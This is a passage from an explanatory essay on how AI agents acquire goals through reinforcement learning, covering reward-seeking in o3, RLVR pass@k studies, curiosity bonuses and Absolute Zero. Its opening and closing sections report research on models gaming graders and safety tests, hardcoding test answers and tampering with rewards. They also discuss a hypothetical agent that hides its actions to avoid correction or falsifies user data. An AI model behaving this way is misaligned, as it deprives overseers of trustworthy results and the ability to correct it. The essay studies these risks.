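The o3 results are evidence that an AI without hunger, fear or ambition can still learn goals other than doing its task. Nobody rewarded the model for pleasing its grader as a separate goal, yet the late checkpoint often put what it thought the grader wanted ahead of what it thought its developers wanted. Several goals can fit the same rewards, so designers can choose the rewards without choosing which goal the agent learns.

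A reward-seeker might behave well while a good grader is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues worry about what it would do with no grader, or with one it could fool. It might also pass safety tests by working out what they reward, which would make its good results less informative. More varied training examples, the remedy for CoinRun, may not work here, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards still gets full reward, so training would not correct its reward-seeking.

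Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do well in training. Models can also find flaws in their training tasks without being told to look for them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes deliberately built into four games, including one in which they could tamper with their reward.

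### How deep do these tendencies go?

There is good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning reliably produces reward-seekers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt, compared checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It did not find the effect that Højmark and colleagues had found in o3. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models, trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does show that such training need not affect every model the same way.

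Cheating also carries over from one problem to another less easily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 ways to cheat. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over to new problems. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily, which may partly explain why Højmark and colleagues found such a large effect in gpt-oss-120b.

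Even researchers who worry about these motivations don't claim that they are fully formed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, but that this behaviour is still somewhat incoherent. *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that such motivations will arise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

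Further training can also change an agent's tendencies. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, where the benefits extended to subjects left out of training. Its results on other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data was not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

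Better test results after corrective training could mean that a model has new priorities, or only that it has learned what graders reward in more situations. Researchers could test which is true by repeating the experiment with contradictory documents after that training. If the model's honesty still depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, the training would have changed its behaviour without removing its tendency to seek reward.

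## Do today's language-model agents follow the same recipe?

The most general AI agents of 2026 are language models, including the ones that solved ARC-AGI-3's games and beat Minecraft. Part of their training resembles XLand's, in that a program scores their results on a huge number of tasks. But the first XLand agents started as random networks, while a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before it gets its first task reward.

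### Three stages of training

Companies publish little about how they train their best models, but the published methods usually have three stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next fragment of text, much as Gato learned to predict the next recorded action.

In the second stage, the model copies example answers and then gets rewards for answers that people prefer. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this kind of rating "human prejudgement" because the rater judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, a rater might approve a cake recipe without anyone baking the cake.

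The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests to pass.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Is there a task reward? | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | predicting text | No | the text, with the knowledge and skills in it |
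| Instruction and preference training | example answers, then scores for preferred ones | Only loosely, since the score measures approval | examples and preferences |
| RLVR | a program's check of the result | Yes | usually the problems and the correct answers |

In a common version of RLVR, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄:

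Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, A is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight fail, A is zero for every attempt. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although it most needs to learn from the hardest problems.

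This is the earlier difficulty of finding the first reward, and pretraining removes much of it. In the chain of ten choices, an agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time after pretraining succeeds about once in nine attempts, rather than once in a million. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data "reduced the reliance on exploration" in this way.

### Does the reward stage add new abilities?

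Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A made-up example with two problems shows why k matters:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
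|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the original, or base, model can solve both problems with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of up to 32 billion weights, on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

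Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. By contrast, training the base model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions improved results at every k, so it could learn new ways to solve problems when given examples of them.

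Other experiments support the idea that RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matched the results of reward training without training the base model further, by choosing more carefully among the answers it could produce.

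Agents that work through a computer's command line seem to change in a similar way. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that skills an agent rarely used before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare afterwards, and that it still tended to use the same skills together. Training mainly changed how the agent selected and combined its skills.

Using existing skills more reliably can still be a large gain. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000, but at 99% it finishes more than a third. Practice on short tasks could therefore help a model complete a long task that the base model would almost never complete. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving the parts of a solution can produce complete solutions that were absent before.

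### When reward training goes further

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest case of a new ability. It uses a family of artificial puzzles that a small model never fully solved in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. The training therefore seems to have done more than make an existing solution more reliable.

Failing 128 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, though. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem would fail 256 attempts in a row about 97% of the time. A long training run makes far more attempts, so it might find a solution that the test missed.

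Whether RLVR can build a new ability seems to depend on what the model can already do. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught models new combinations of skills if they had first learned each skill separately. When a model had learned the combinations by copying examples, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable, and the model from before reinforcement learning matched it when allowed up to 32 attempts per problem.

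Qu (2026) found in *Primitives and Paths* that having the separate skills isn't always enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can apply a function f and a function g, and its task is to work out f(g(x)). If it never produces a complete solution during training, it never gets a reward and doesn't improve. Qu saw this happen in small models that could carry out every step reliably. With a modest number of worked examples of the combination, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

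Cai and colleagues used the same remedy on harder problems. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 maths problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the models also trained on worked solutions, the gain can't all be credited to reward.

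The choice of tasks also matters, as it did in XLand. In the command-line experiments, training on a filtered set of tasks produced larger gains than an earlier method that used the full set, by 106% on one test and 30% on another. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when they get rewards for correct answers. More exploration would not obviously help with those problems.

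These experiments mostly used small open models, so they can't establish how much the reward stage adds to the largest ones. They show that task reward works much better when a model can already produce part of the answer, an ability language models get largely from human text.

### Adding curiosity

Language models also face sparse rewards, because often only the final answer gets a score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists curiosity bonuses and curricula among the remedies. *CDE* (2025) bases one such bonus on how unlikely the model considered its own answer:

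B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer. B is about 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. The formula does not depend on what the answer means, so the bonus is intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition.

Gibberish is also unlikely, so the method limits the bonus to a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. If wrong answers score 0, they get no bonus, so the bonus can favour an unusual correct answer over an ordinary one but can't help the model find its first correct answer. If wrong answers score −1, unusual failures can get a larger bonus than ordinary ones, so the model can learn even when every attempt fails.

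Older curiosity methods are harder to transfer to language models. Random Network Distillation, for instance, needs extra networks, which complicate training at that scale. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead derives its novelty bonus from the model's own internal representations, so it can reward answers the model represents differently from others.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives extra credit to choices the model makes when it is uncertain. Unlike Dreamer's entropy term, this doesn't directly push the model to be more random. The researchers report substantial improvements over ordinary RLVR, even at large k, where Yue and colleagues had found that trained models fell behind. This is evidence that an exploration bonus can help, but not that language models need one, since ordinary RLVR also improves them.

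Meta-reinforcement learning, the method behind AdA, can encourage exploration through task reward alone. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies it to language models, as did the earlier experiment with games such as Minesweeper. Because language models have also learned from many descriptions of people experimenting, their success is weaker evidence than AdA's that task reward can teach exploration from scratch.

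### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model invents problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees some of its earlier problems and is told to write a different one. Python runs the new program to find the correct output, and the system rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

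The model then has to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. As the solver, it gets a reward for a correct answer. As the proposer, its reward depends on p, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The formula rewards the proposer most for problems that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts at each problem, the proposer gets 7/8 of a point for a problem solved once, 1/2 for one solved four times, and 1/8 for one solved seven times.

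A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. The maths gain is striking because the model practised only on its own programming problems. "Zero" refers only to the problems used in this stage, since the model had already learned from human text and code during pretraining. Another model, Llama 3.1, gained more from an existing set of human-made maths problems (4.5 points) than from its own problems (3.2 points).

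The proposer's reward is best described as intrinsic. It depends on how well the model does at goals it sets itself, and the formula is the same whatever those goals are about. AdA's curriculum used a somewhat similar signal, but only to choose AdA's tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer and solver share the same weights, so the reward trains the model itself to seek out problems near the limit of its ability. This makes the model an autotelic agent in Colas and Oudeyer's sense.

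Zhao and colleagues say the proposer should maximise learning progress, but its reward measures difficulty. Suppose the model writes a program that outputs yes or no after a calculation too long for the model to follow. It can guess the output correctly half the time without learning anything, and the proposer still gets half a point.

The proposer's intrinsic reward also contributed surprisingly little. In tests on a 7-billion-weight general model, the full system averaged 46.8%, compared with 39.8% for the original model. When the researchers stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for problems, the average was still 45.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on the reward. Removing the earlier problems from the prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8%, which suggests that variety mattered more than the reward.

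### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to rely much less on human data. They argue that imitation can't take an agent beyond what people already know, and that good human data is running out in fields such as maths and programming. As an alternative, they point to AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks them.

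In their proposal, an agent would learn continuously over months or years, and its rewards would come from the measured consequences of its actions, such as exam results for a tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a climate scientist. A neural network would turn the user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination over time using the user's feedback.

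Silver and Sutton call this adjustable reward "intrinsic" in a footnote because it serves the broader aim of satisfying the user. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition it is extrinsic, because it depends on the meaning of a measurement such as heart rate. Curiosity has a smaller place in the proposal, though Silver and Sutton call for new exploration methods that can discover behaviour unlike anything people do.

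A serious objection is that an agent could raise these measurements in ways the user would hate. A fitness agent might pressure its user into exhausting exercise or falsify the step count. Feedback from the user helps only if the agent can't get good feedback by deceiving them. Silver and Sutton answer that people could gradually correct a bad reward, as they correct one another's goals, but admit that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

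Gradual correction is a good answer for agents whose mistakes are visible and reversible. It is much less convincing for an agent that can plan years ahead, because it might foresee that correction would get in its way and hide what it is doing. Concern for other people restrains most humans in this position, and language models may pick up some of the same behaviour from human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from measurements would not have that source of restraint. This is a reason to build in social drives for safety rather than competence.

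### Which claims can language models test?

Language models, like SIMA 2, can't be counterexamples to either earlier claim about curiosity, however capable they become, because both claims exclude agents that learned from human examples.

Language models are much better evidence against the claim about bodily needs. They have no equivalent of blood sugar to keep near a set point, yet they are competent at a far wider range of tasks than any XLand agent. A defender could reply that the people who wrote the training text had bodies, but that would change the claim from what an agent needs in order to learn to where knowledge originally comes from.

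Language-model agents are also good evidence against the claim about self-chosen goals, at least when their training is public. The models studied by Yue and colleagues were trained on problems chosen by people and then solved unfamiliar ones, though mostly in maths and programming. The most capable models would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether they set some of their own tasks in training.

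Preference training, the second stage, complicates the question of whether an agent needs social rewards. It rewards a model for answers that people approve of, across all kinds of requests. That is close to a built-in reward for approval, even though the model may not want approval for its own sake. Some of the models in these experiments went straight from pretraining to RLVR and still became good at maths, but they are much narrower than the assistants people use. The XLand agents and AdA are cleaner tests because they were never rewarded for approval.
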